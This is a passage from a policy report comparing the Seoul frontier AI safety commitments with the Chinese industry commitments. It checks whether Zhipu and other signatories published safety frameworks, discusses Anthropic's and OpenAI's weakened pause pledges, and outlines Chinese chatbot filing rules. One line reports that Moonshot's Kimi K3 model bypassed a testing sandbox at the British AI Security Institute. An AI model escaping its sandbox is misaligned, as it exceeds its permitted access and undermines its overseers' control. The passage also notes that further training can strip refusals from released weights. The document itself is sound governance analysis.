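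Under the second outcome, accountability, the company promises in paragraph VI to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. Under the third, transparency, it promises in paragraph VII to tell the public how it is implementing the rest, and in paragraph VIII to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging its risks and its framework.

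The promise to stop in paragraph IV depends on the thresholds in paragraph II, which the company writes itself. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, but nobody has to approve the result. The main protection against meaningless thresholds is in the definitions, which state that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached one. "The model poses an unacceptable biological risk" would not meet that standard, but "The model helps people with no training in biology to grow a dangerous virus" would, because testers could recruit such people and try it.

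The text gives a signatory other ways to avoid being held to its promises. The company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. Paragraph VII also lets it withhold information if publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should still share that information with trusted parties such as its home government, defined as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. An American developer could therefore have only Zhipu's public summary while the Chinese government had the test results.

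The commitments cover only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer that was a year behind could therefore argue that none of its models qualified. That argument is weaker for Zhipu because GLM-5.2 reached the global top three on a major benchmark. A Chinese developer that had taken the lead, the situation that worries advocates of racing, could not make the argument at all, because its leading model would be a frontier model by definition.

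### The Chinese Commitments

The Chinese signatories first say they want to seize a new round of development opportunities and will use safety measures to support "high-quality development". They then make six commitments, which appear in full in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024).

In Commitment I, which concerns organisation, each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up a specialised team to assess risks, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises to define "realistic" risk baselines and to take appropriate safety measures when it releases a model as open source.

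Commitment II has the firmest timing. Companies promise to have experts red-team their models before every release or update. For large models, they prioritize tests of general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These fields are listed as examples, so a company could also test whether its models help with weapons, but the text doesn't mention weapons or call for such tests.

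Commitments III and IV read like the work of an experienced information security department. Companies promise to protect data by detecting attempts to poison their training data, encrypting the data they hold on customers' business, and stopping models from leaking users' private information. They promise to protect infrastructure with regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's own systems, and an incident plan that assigns responsibilities. These promises are more concrete than the corresponding passages in the Seoul text, which focus on preventing the theft of model weights. An auditor with access to the company could check most of these promises, but a foreign competitor could not.

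In Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and to describe each model's abilities, suitable uses, limitations and risks in its documentation or service agreement. In Commitment VI, they promise to study frontier applications, such as agents and AI-controlled robots, for bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements, and to share what they find.

The baselines in Commitment I are the nearest thing in the Chinese text to the Seoul thresholds. A sympathetic reader could treat the two as equivalent, a reading that Chinese usage allows but doesn't require. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes OpenAI's safety framework as a set of baseline requirements under which OpenAI deploys only models of medium risk or lower. That kind of baseline limits what a company can release. But a few pages later, the report advises developers to establish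 a safety baseline at the design stage, meaning a common security architecture and entry standards, which is closer to a minimum engineering standard. The Chinese wording behind "realistic" is also softer than the English, and means baselines that suit practical needs. A company could adopt either kind of baseline, keep it private, and truthfully say it had met Commitment I.

The Chinese text includes a clause on open-source releases. At Seoul, companies promised to secure weights they had not released, but said nothing specific about the decision to release them. That decision matters more than securing unreleased weights for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish the weights of many of their models. However, the "appropriate" measures in the Chinese clause could mean anything from months of testing to a line in the licence.

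### The promises side by side

The table gives the results of the four tests for every numbered promise and for the Seoul duty to publish a framework. A company's framework should describe how the company carries out paragraphs I to VI, so the summit deadline applies indirectly to those paragraphs.

| Promise | Is the act specified? | Is there a date? | Is there a public product? | Is there a stopping condition? |
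|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul:** safety framework | Yes | Yes, the summit of February 2025 | Yes | Through paragraph IV |
| I. Assess risks | Partly, the company chooses the tests | Before deployment | Through the framework | No |
| II. Set thresholds | Yes | Through the framework | Yes, with reasons and examples | Defines the trigger |
| III. Plan safeguards | Partly | Through the framework | Yes, in the framework | No |
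| IV. Act when a model reaches a threshold | Yes | Through the framework | Yes, the process | **Yes** |
| V. Keep investing | No | No | Through the framework | No |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Partly, "sufficient" is undefined | Through the framework | Through the framework | No |
| VII. Be transparent | Partly | No | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | Yes | No | Yes | No |
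| **Chinese:** I. Teams, baselines, open-source measures | Partly, the team is clear and the baselines are not | No | No | No |
| II. Test models | Yes | Before each release or update | No | No |
| III. Secure data | Yes | No | No | No |
| IV. Secure infrastructure | Yes | No | No | No |
| V. Be transparent | Partly | No | Yes, in documentation or service agreements | No |
| VI. Research frontier risks | No | No | Yes, research findings | No |

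The Chinese text does fairly well on the first test, because several of its promises describe an act more precisely than their Seoul counterparts do. It does badly on the others. A company can red-team a model before release, as Commitment II requires, learn that the model is dangerous, and release it anyway without breaking a promise. The text also sets no date by which anyone has to publish anything.

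The Seoul text does better on promises an outsider can check largely because of paragraphs II and IV. Without them, it would be another list of good practices with a publication date, and the two texts would differ little.

### Why the Chinese text has no red lines

The wording fits Singer's suggestion that Beijing avoided red lines for the sake of growth. The signatories present safety as a support for development, test models to improve performance as well as safety, and choose baselines to suit practical needs. Some of the six commitments would take money and a little time, but none would require a company to give up a product.

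But Beijing cannot have objected to every promise containing red lines. Zhipu, which has state funding, had already accepted the Seoul text, and MiniMax and 01.AI soon followed. Chinese institutions with official backing have also discussed thresholds. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that later released the revised commitments, called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks in its founding document, published in February 2025. In its 2026 report, CAICT advises companies to define how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's framework as the example.

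Singer's explanation therefore works better in a narrower form. Officials and their advisers seem comfortable with red lines in diplomacy, research and advice, but more hesitant to ask the whole industry to commit to them. That would explain why three start-ups could make the promise abroad when the text put to Alibaba, Huawei and China Mobile at home did not include it.

The drafters may instead have had ordinary product failures in mind. In the fields they chose for testing, a bad model might give poor medical advice or make an unfair lending decision. Engineers can correct such a model after release, so a rule about abandoning it would seem excessive. If this is right, nobody considered whether Chinese companies should stop at a biological weapons threshold, and the missing clause is weak evidence about whether they would.

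Singer's comparison counts against this explanation. If the drafters borrowed from Seoul, as the similar wording suggests, they had seen the promise to stop. The two texts overlap mostly in the good practices from the Seoul preamble, and also in parts of paragraphs I, III and VI. Paragraphs II and IV have no clear counterpart, and the drafters are unlikely to have left out exactly those by accident. Still, they may not have seen those paragraphs as central to the document. CAICT's 2026 report summarises the Seoul signatories' promises in half a sentence, as completing specified tests before release, and mentions neither thresholds nor stopping. So short a summary is weak evidence, but it is consistent with reading Seoul as a promise about testing.

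On balance, the omission looks deliberate, and the motive Singer suggests is plausible but unproven. If the drafters left out the promise to stop only because they never thought it important, advocates of restraint can hope that Chinese companies would accept one if asked.

### The July 2025 restatement

The July 2025 revision left the first five commitments unchanged, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on that month's World AI Conference. The revised text still did not define the baselines, set a publication deadline or include a stop clause.

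The changes are in Commitment VI and a new Commitment VII. Under the original Commitment VI, companies promised only research. In the bilingual text that Secrss republished, they promise to study more closely how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and also to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". Neither phrase has a definition. The revision also dropped the references to agents, robots and uncontrollable elements, which were the closest the original came to addressing the fear that humans might lose control of AI.

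The drafters knew what a definition might have included. At the same session, Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then led the presentation of a text that mentions none of them. His speech is good evidence that the institution behind the commitments takes these dangers seriously, but their absence from the text is equally good evidence that the institution was not ready to write them into a company's duties.

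Under Commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies are to join global discussions on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Much of the rest concerns public education, skills training and narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI. It fails the four tests because it names no specific act, date, required publication or stopping condition. It could still be useful to an advocate of restraint, since a Chinese company invited to compare safety tests with an American one could cite it as permission.

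It is harder to tell who has promised to follow the revised text. According to its preamble, the network's members launched it, and these are institutions such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. But the duties are plainly written for companies, including the one about a safety team "within the enterprise". CAICT planned to work with companies that had signed, which suggests that it expected the December 2024 signatories to accept the additions, but it did not say that any had.

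The dispute over DeepSeek's absence from the second round comes from this uncertainty. The confusion may have arisen because the number of signatories increased that summer. Among the changes in the updated commitments, Concordia AI reported that a new website listed five more companies: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Someone who saw five new names beside a new text could easily conclude that there had been a second signing and that DeepSeek had missed it.

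In January 2026, however, CAICT reported that 22 companies had signed the December 2024 commitments, and said only that it had led the release of the July text. The 17 original signatories and five new ones make 22, so DeepSeek was presumably still among them.

This supports the reader who objected to the article by Elmgren and colleagues, but the reader was wrong to call the revised text a work plan. It consists of commitments in the same form as the original. No company is known to have signed the revised text, so advocates of restraint should not count its new promise to prevent misuse as one that DeepSeek or any other company has made.

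### One failed test under both texts

Suppose Zhipu has finished a new model, GLM-X, and plans to publish its weights. Zhipu's testers ask volunteers with no training in biology to use the model to plan the production of a dangerous virus. The volunteers do far better than a second group that has only a search engine. Zhipu trains GLM-X to refuse such requests and repeats the test. On Zhipu's own servers, where a filter also screens the answers, the volunteers now get no useful help. But the filter is not part of the weights, and when the testers train a copy of the weights further, they remove the refusals within a few days.

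Suppose first that Zhipu has published a framework with a suitable threshold, for example that no model may give novices substantial help in making a biological weapon. The first test shows that GLM-X exceeds this threshold without safeguards. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments then lets Zhipu deploy the model only in a form that keeps the remaining risk below the threshold. Zhipu may sell access through its own servers but may not publish the weights, because the safeguards would not hold once the weights were public. The text does not define deployment, but it would be strange if publishing the weights did not count.

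An outsider could check part of this. If the weights never appeared, Zhipu would have behaved as promised, although nobody outside could tell whether it had acted for safety or to sell access. If they did appear, Zhipu might have broken its promise, or raised its threshold, which it would have to announce and justify. It might also have judged the second test leniently and withheld the details under the exception in paragraph VII. That would be the hardest case to expose unless outsiders downloaded the weights and ran the test themselves, which a competitor could not do with a model that stays on a company's servers.

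Now assume that Zhipu has published no framework, or one with no threshold for biological weapons. Anyone can see that it has failed to do what it promised in the preamble or in paragraph II. But it is much harder to show that publishing GLM-X breaks the promise to stop, because there is no threshold for the model to exceed. If a signatory misses the publication deadline, then, outsiders can hardly check its promise to stop, which is the part of the text that matters most to premise 3.

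Under the Chinese text, Zhipu has already kept Commitment II by testing the model before release. Commitment I requires appropriate measures for an open-source release, and Zhipu could argue that training GLM-X to refuse was one. Commitment V requires Zhipu to tell the public about risks, so it adds a warning to the documentation and can then publish the weights. A critic could object if Zhipu had set a baseline that ruled out such a release, but Zhipu does not have to publish its baselines, so the critic would probably not know that one had been broken.

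The critic would have a better case under the July 2025 wording, because a company that publishes a model whose refusals can be removed in days has hardly prevented its misuse in a high-risk scenario. Zhipu could reply that the text doesn't specify how much prevention is required, and that Zhipu never signed that version.

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments as well as the Chinese ones, so the stricter promise applies to it. If DeepSeek or Alibaba had built the same model and obtained the same results, either could publish the weights with a warning without breaking any promise it had made. The two texts would therefore give an American developer that was holding back an equivalent model reason to expect restraint from Zhipu, but not from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

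## Checking what the signatories delivered

Zhipu's promise to stop is worth relying on only if Zhipu has published a framework with thresholds. Publication is the easiest part of the Seoul Commitments to check, because a checker only has to find out whether the document exists. If it does, the checker can look for thresholds and a promise to stop, then compare the document with what the company does. Checks on the Chinese signatories rarely get as far as that comparison.

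### Zhipu's missing framework

The earliest public tally is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that links to each company's framework. METR named Zhipu among seven signatories that had not yet published one. The page is undated, but it includes MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined on 7 February 2025, and a framework that OpenAI replaced on 15 April 2025. So it probably describes the weeks just after the deadline.

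A few months later Zhipu gave a different account. For the July 2025 edition of its index of safety practices, the Future of Life Institute sent developers a questionnaire in which it asked signatories to choose the best description of their framework from four options. Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress", as did OpenAI and xAI. The institute used almost the same words for Zhipu in its late-2025 table of Seoul signatories.

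The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that July, changed the entry again, listing Zhipu's framework as not published. This time Zhipu agreed, choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" from the same options in a survey sent out on 20 April 2026. The institute wrote the options, so the "yet" is not evidence that a framework is coming.

It is more likely that Zhipu's 2025 answer was wrong than that the company published a framework that year and then withdrew it. Elmgren and colleagues, writing between the two surveys, found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and nobody seems to have kept a copy of a Zhipu framework. Whoever filled in the form may have ticked the wrong box, or counted an internal policy or the company's work under the Chinese Commitments as a framework.

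The institute could have caught the mistake by asking for a link. It had reason to check Zhipu's claim to have published a whole framework, because elsewhere in the 2025 questionnaire Zhipu declined to describe even its safety team, calling the matter confidential. In the late-2025 table, the institute marked Anthropic's and xAI's entries as based on their survey answers, but not Zhipu's, so readers would have taken Zhipu's compliance for the institute's own finding.

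The 2026 answer is more credible than the 2025 one because it is unfavourable to Zhipu. A company has an obvious reason to say it kept a promise and little reason to say falsely that it didn't.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Whether Zhipu published a framework between then and December 2026 is unconfirmed. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 for safety work, but this does not show that it published one, because a company can delay a release without disclosing what level of risk would make it cancel the release.

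### MiniMax and 01.AI

The evidence on the other two Chinese signatories, MiniMax and 01.AI, is older. METR listed both as having no framework in early 2025, and the finding by Elmgren and colleagues covers them up to that autumn. Neither is in the 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, which chose companies mainly by their rank on a model capability leaderboard. The two companies had no known framework by late 2025, and their position in 2026 is unconfirmed.

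These two signatories have less excuse than their size suggests, because both joined three days before a widely known deadline. Either could argue that its models were too far behind to count as frontier AI, but then it is hard to see why it signed a text about frontier AI.

According to METR's page, 11 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published a framework, IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and seven had published nothing. The seven were all three Chinese signatories, Mistral of France, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and the American companies Nvidia and Inflection. Eight of the 11 American signatories had published a framework.

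Chinese signatories did worse than American ones, but three companies are too few to show much about a country, and two of the three had only just joined. The list is better evidence about Zhipu, which had signed almost nine months earlier.

### What the 2026 index measures

The index is the most detailed public comparison of Chinese and Western developers. The Future of Life Institute covered nine companies, three of them Chinese, and gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, outside test results, press reports and the survey. Seven independent reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and then averaged the areas.

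The table shows the grades for the three Chinese companies, with the top-ranked company and the two lowest-ranked Western ones for comparison. Scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D | F |
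| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D | D- |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** | **F (0.65)** | **F (0.33)** |

One American, one Chinese and one European company failed, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. That is fair for the lowest-scoring companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all scored above 2, and no Chinese company reached 1.

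Under the institute's grading scale for safety frameworks, a company with no credible framework should get an F. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a D- without one, because reviewers gave a little credit for signing commitments and for having a dedicated safety team. Zhipu's D- is therefore not evidence of partial compliance with the Seoul commitments.

The index also gave Zhipu and Alibaba the same grade, although Zhipu had broken a promise to publish and Alibaba had never made one. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare practices, but it makes the index a poor guide to which companies keep their promises.

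The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where the evidence includes tests by outsiders. Zhipu and Alibaba got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind (both C) and well above Meta (D-). These grades are some reason to think that the Chinese models are safer in ordinary use than the companies' silence suggests. They provide little evidence about severe risks, because the benchmarks mostly measure behavior such as refusing harmful requests, and one reviewer compared passing them to clearing "basic functionality".

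In the other areas, the institute depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. It admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the 2026 survey, so reviewers knew more about it than about Alibaba or DeepSeek. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators reflect the institute's own concerns: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Zhipu did well on both, but neither makes a model safer. The institute adds that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, which is separate from what the companies promised.

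### What Zhipu says it does

Zhipu may follow careful procedures that it has never published. The best evidence of this is its answers to the two surveys, which changed from one survey to the other.

| Subject | July 2025 edition | July 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with implementation in progress | None published |
| Safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff |
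| Telling a regulator about a model above the company's unacceptable risk level | Required by a written policy | Required by a written policy |
| Plan to keep artificial general intelligence under control | Internal, and not released because its models were not at that level | Internal, and not released because the field is changing fast |
| Emergency measures, from a list of five | Four, all but a live drill | All five |
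| Training models on dangerous tasks to test them | Biology, chemistry, cyberattack, persuasion and politics | Apparently only deception and autonomy |

Zhipu answered that it has a policy of telling regulators about unacceptable risks, which the Future of Life Institute defined as risks that bar deployment under the company's own safety framework. If Zhipu read the question carefully, it has an internal risk threshold and something like a framework that it has not published. OpenAI, which has published a framework, answered that it had no such notification policy. But Zhipu may have been thinking of its ordinary legal duties to report problems to the authorities, in which case its answer is not evidence of a threshold.

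The last row matters because anyone who downloads Zhipu's weights can train the model further. To learn the worst outcome before release, testers train a copy to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and measure how well it performs. In 2025 Zhipu said it had done this in five areas, more than either of the other companies in that part of the survey. In 2026 it seems to have reported only one area, which was not biology or chemistry, where misuse would be most serious.

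The reason could be innocent, such as a different employee answering or a different model being tested, but outsiders cannot tell without a published report. OpenAI also did no such training for GPT-5.5, whose weights it has not released. It did do this training for its open-weight gpt-oss models, covering biology and cyberattacks, and published the results in a paper that other researchers can criticise.

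Zhipu's Safety Center works on what the company calls immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks and filtering harmful content. This work is useful, but it is different from deciding whether to release a model at all. The institute still credited Zhipu with meaningful preparations for incidents and described it as more transparent than its Chinese peers, which is true, although those peers are not very transparent.

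These answers are all easy to give, and the institute could not verify them, but a few are specific enough to be proved false. A former employee could say whether Zhipu had held a live emergency drill in the previous year, or whether the Safety Center had ten people. On balance, the answers make it more likely that Zhipu does real safety work, but they do not show that it would give up a model.

### The July 2025 disclosures

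DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised a framework, so they should be judged by whether they have the teams, tests and protections described in the Chinese Commitments. The main evidence is the July 2025 disclosures, which DeepSeek and other large companies posted on a website run by CAICT.

In the disclosures, the companies describe their own conduct. They probably include information on safety teams and test datasets, since CAICT had asked signatories to report on both by that March. If the accounts are accurate, they count in the companies' favour, and anyone who says that Chinese signatories delivered nothing is ignoring them.

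It is more doubtful whether anyone had checked them. When CAICT released the revised framework that month, it said in the announcement, republished by Secrss, that it would next work with the signatories to implement the framework through disclosure, testing and verification. The announcement also says that foreign experts at the Shanghai conference highly praised the companies' practice and results, but it reports no test of any company's claims.

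CAICT would be well placed to verify the commitments because it can ask companies for records that a foreign researcher would never see. But it also promotes the commitments and has an interest in their success. A published CAICT audit would therefore be more credible than a company's own claims, but less credible than an audit by someone with no stake in the result.

The closest thing to an outside check on DeepSeek is the American government's jailbreaking test of R1-0528, which assessed the model rather than the company's procedures. DeepSeek may have red-teamed the model as promised and released it anyway, which would be consistent with both the disclosures and the test.

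The people who grade these companies may also have missed the disclosures. The Future of Life Institute quoted the Chinese Commitments in its evidence sheets on safety frameworks for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, but did not mention what the companies had posted about carrying them out. Someone searching mainly in English can easily miss documents on a Chinese ministry site. The omission probably made little difference to the framework grades, because the Commitments do not commit companies to setting thresholds, but it could have mattered for questions about teams and testing.

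### Western signatories under the same test

Mistral, the leading European developer, is in the same position as Zhipu. It was one of the UK government's original 16 signatories, had no framework when METR compiled its list, and still had none in the 2026 index. It got an F for frameworks, one step below Zhipu, and the lowest overall score of the nine. If Zhipu's missing framework is taken as proof that Chinese promises are worthless, the same reasoning applies to European promises, unless there is a reason to treat the two cases differently.

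xAI shows how little publication can guarantee. It has a framework, with numerical limits for some risks, so it passes the test that Zhipu fails. But according to the Future of Life Institute, the framework does not link those limits to particular safeguards or say who decides on a release. It also allows that a model's benefits may outweigh a risk revealed by a benchmark. Reviewers gave it a D, one step above what Zhipu got for having no framework at all.

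The other American companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all published fuller frameworks. The institute found that all four had since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause:

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training of larger models or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up | February 2026: delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
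| OpenAI | First version: deploy only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | April 2025: halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, with room to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: put deployment or development on hold | Version 2.0: a hold is possible. Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment to one |
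| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level, and do not release at the "high" level | April 2026: develop or deploy with safeguards |

One reviewer said that all the developers excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors do not follow similar ones. The wording that the institute quotes supports this for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for Google DeepMind and Meta, which softened their pledges without mentioning rivals in the quoted passages. Google DeepMind has dropped its promise to put development on hold, though it still says that it will release a model externally only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

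OpenAI's exception allows it to relax a requirement because of a competitor only if it says so publicly, judges that this does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An outsider could check the public statement, but probably not the judgement about risk.

### Anthropic's competitor condition

Anthropic's change bears most directly on the race argument because its new pledge depends on its position in the race. The company promises to hold a model back where necessary, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

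Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that could do most of its researchers' work, but its safeguards against the model sabotaging that work are not good enough. Anthropic has promised to wait if it believes it is a year ahead of everyone else. If a rival announces a nearly as capable model six months later, and Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead, the promise no longer binds it, even though its own model is as dangerous as before.

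According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. A careful company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one, which could leave the world worse off. This is close to the race argument, with the important difference that Anthropic still promises restraint when its position allows.

The wording doesn't distinguish between Chinese and American rivals, so OpenAI could end Anthropic's duty to wait even if no Chinese developer did anything. If American developers stay close behind one another, a promise of this kind would rarely bind any of them, whatever Zhipu does.

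The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, which outsiders can't check. Under the policy, Anthropic may compare its own risks with its competitors' to justify going ahead, but if the comparison plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. An outside reviewer is also to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

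It is unclear whether the new policy breaks the Seoul Commitments. Their promise not to develop or deploy a model above a company's threshold has no exception for a close race. If Anthropic passed its own threshold because a rival had caught up, it would break that promise on any natural reading. But the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and lets them define thresholds using "other relevant risk factors". Anthropic could argue that competitors' behaviour is one of those factors. That argument would fit the wording but largely defeat the promise's purpose, which was to make companies stop even when stopping would hurt their business.

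A weaker pledge also doesn't prove weaker conduct. All four companies could still decide to pause, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. According to the institute, these statements were heavily conditional, requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and nobody committed to stopping first.

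Chinese frameworks would help show what a Chinese company means by stopping and at what point it would stop. Somebody has to know this if American companies will stop only when Chinese ones verifiably do. Zhipu promised to publish this information but, by its own account, had not done so by mid-2026.

### How American companies kept an earlier promise

American companies had made voluntary promises before Seoul. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments the White House had collected from 2023 onwards. They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half.

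The companies did worst on their promise to protect unreleased model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some were surely protecting their weights, which are worth a great deal of money, but had decided not to describe how. The scores therefore show that outsiders could not confirm that the companies had kept this promise, but not that the companies broke it.

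Chinese companies deserve the same allowance, but only for promises that they could keep in private. Zhipu may be protecting its weights or testing its models without telling anyone. But it also promised to publish a framework, and the lack of public evidence of one means that it broke that promise.

### Putting documents under the right name

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which comes closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than any document from a Chinese company. It uses red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. Together with the laboratory's test results, it shows that Chinese researchers can write a framework with thresholds and test models against them.

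Shanghai AI Lab's framework does not fulfil any company's promise. The lab signed neither text, and as far as is known, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have not adopted the framework as their own. The lab's thresholds therefore do not oblige Zhipu to withhold a model. That would change if Zhipu formally adopted the framework and said who would apply it, which might be the quickest way for it to meet its overdue commitment.

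The Future of Life Institute made two smaller errors of this kind in its evidence sheets on frameworks. The sheets list Zhipu with DeepSeek and Alibaba under the Chinese text and quote the Seoul text only for Mistral, although the institute records elsewhere that Zhipu signed at Seoul. A reviewer who relied on the sheets would not have seen the promise to stop beside Zhipu's name. The sheets also date the three Chinese companies' signatures to 2024 but quote the revised wording of July 2025, including the duty to prevent misuse. No company is known to have signed that version.

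There are apparent clerical errors as well. In the 2026 survey appendix, an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to appear in both Google's and OpenAI's columns. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, but the table of Seoul signatories lists implementation as in progress. The institute may have disagreed with the company, or someone may have copied the wrong entry. Neither discrepancy affects the finding about Zhipu, which rests on two entries that agree.

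Anyone repeating the check on Zhipu should start with the company's own websites, in Chinese and English, and search for both 智谱 and Z.ai. The document can have any title but must be in the company's name. A technical report on a GLM model, user terms or a disclosure to CAICT would count only if it set risk thresholds and a response to crossing them.

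## Separating company promises from Chinese state rules

A Chinese developer that tests a model before release could be keeping its promise, obeying the law, or following official guidance that it would be unwise to ignore. The reason matters in the race argument because outsiders can learn something about a developer's intentions from testing it does to keep a promise. If a regulator insists on the testing, they learn about the regulator instead, and the testing will probably last only as long as the regulator cares.

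For anyone who hopes that premise 3 is false, one advantage of law over promises is that it also covers developers that promised nothing. Moonshot signed neither text, and in August 2026 its Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese law on escaping models would apply to Moonshot even though Zhipu's promise does not.

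### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, finalised its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. A provider now goes through roughly these steps:

1. It works out whether it has to file. The duty covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any popular chatbot.
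2. It checks its training data, at least 96% of which must count as safe.
3. It tests the chatbot on risky prompts. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. It files through the local office of the regulator, and the CAC announces which services have completed the national procedure.
5. A company that only builds an application on somebody else's filed model registers the application locally instead.

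The percentages come from requirements in force since November 2025, as described in 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the requirements. Unsafe material includes content about subverting the state, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing. Another 446 followed in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 48 more in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and 72 in March and April. That makes 868 by the end of April, if no provider withdrew. Another seven services, which run on mobile phones, completed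 their filings in July. The regime applies widely, but few of these services can involve a frontier model.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the evaluations under the 2023 measures as focused primarily on politically sensitive content. A 95% pass mark would also be a poor safeguard against severe risks. A regulator may tolerate a chatbot that answers one awkward political question in 20. But if each request for help with a pathogen had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

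The guidance for providers has covered severe risks only briefly. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee guided by the CAC, suggested in a technical document that providers watch for deception, self-replication, and misuse in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the committee set no concrete tests for these risks. When it began turning the document into a national standard that May, the first draft did not specify these risks.

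The filing duty also seems not to cover models that a laboratory uses only internally, since these cannot influence public opinion. Zhipu's Seoul promises extend to training and development, and if Zhipu keeps them at those stages, the filing regime is unlikely to be the reason.

Still, Chinese companies had to delay chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the measures, and they released several major products once the measures took effect, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The officials were worried about content, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would treat a biological risk. But Beijing accepted the delay when its companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT, which makes it harder to argue that China would never hold its developers back during a race.

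The regulator also enforces its rules. By July 2026, the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the Chinese Commitments.

### Rules that reach severe risks

Chinese officials have written a good deal about severe risks, mostly in non-binding documents. TC260 has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first, from September 2024, it said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, a year later, it added a principle on preventing loss of control. It also warned that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

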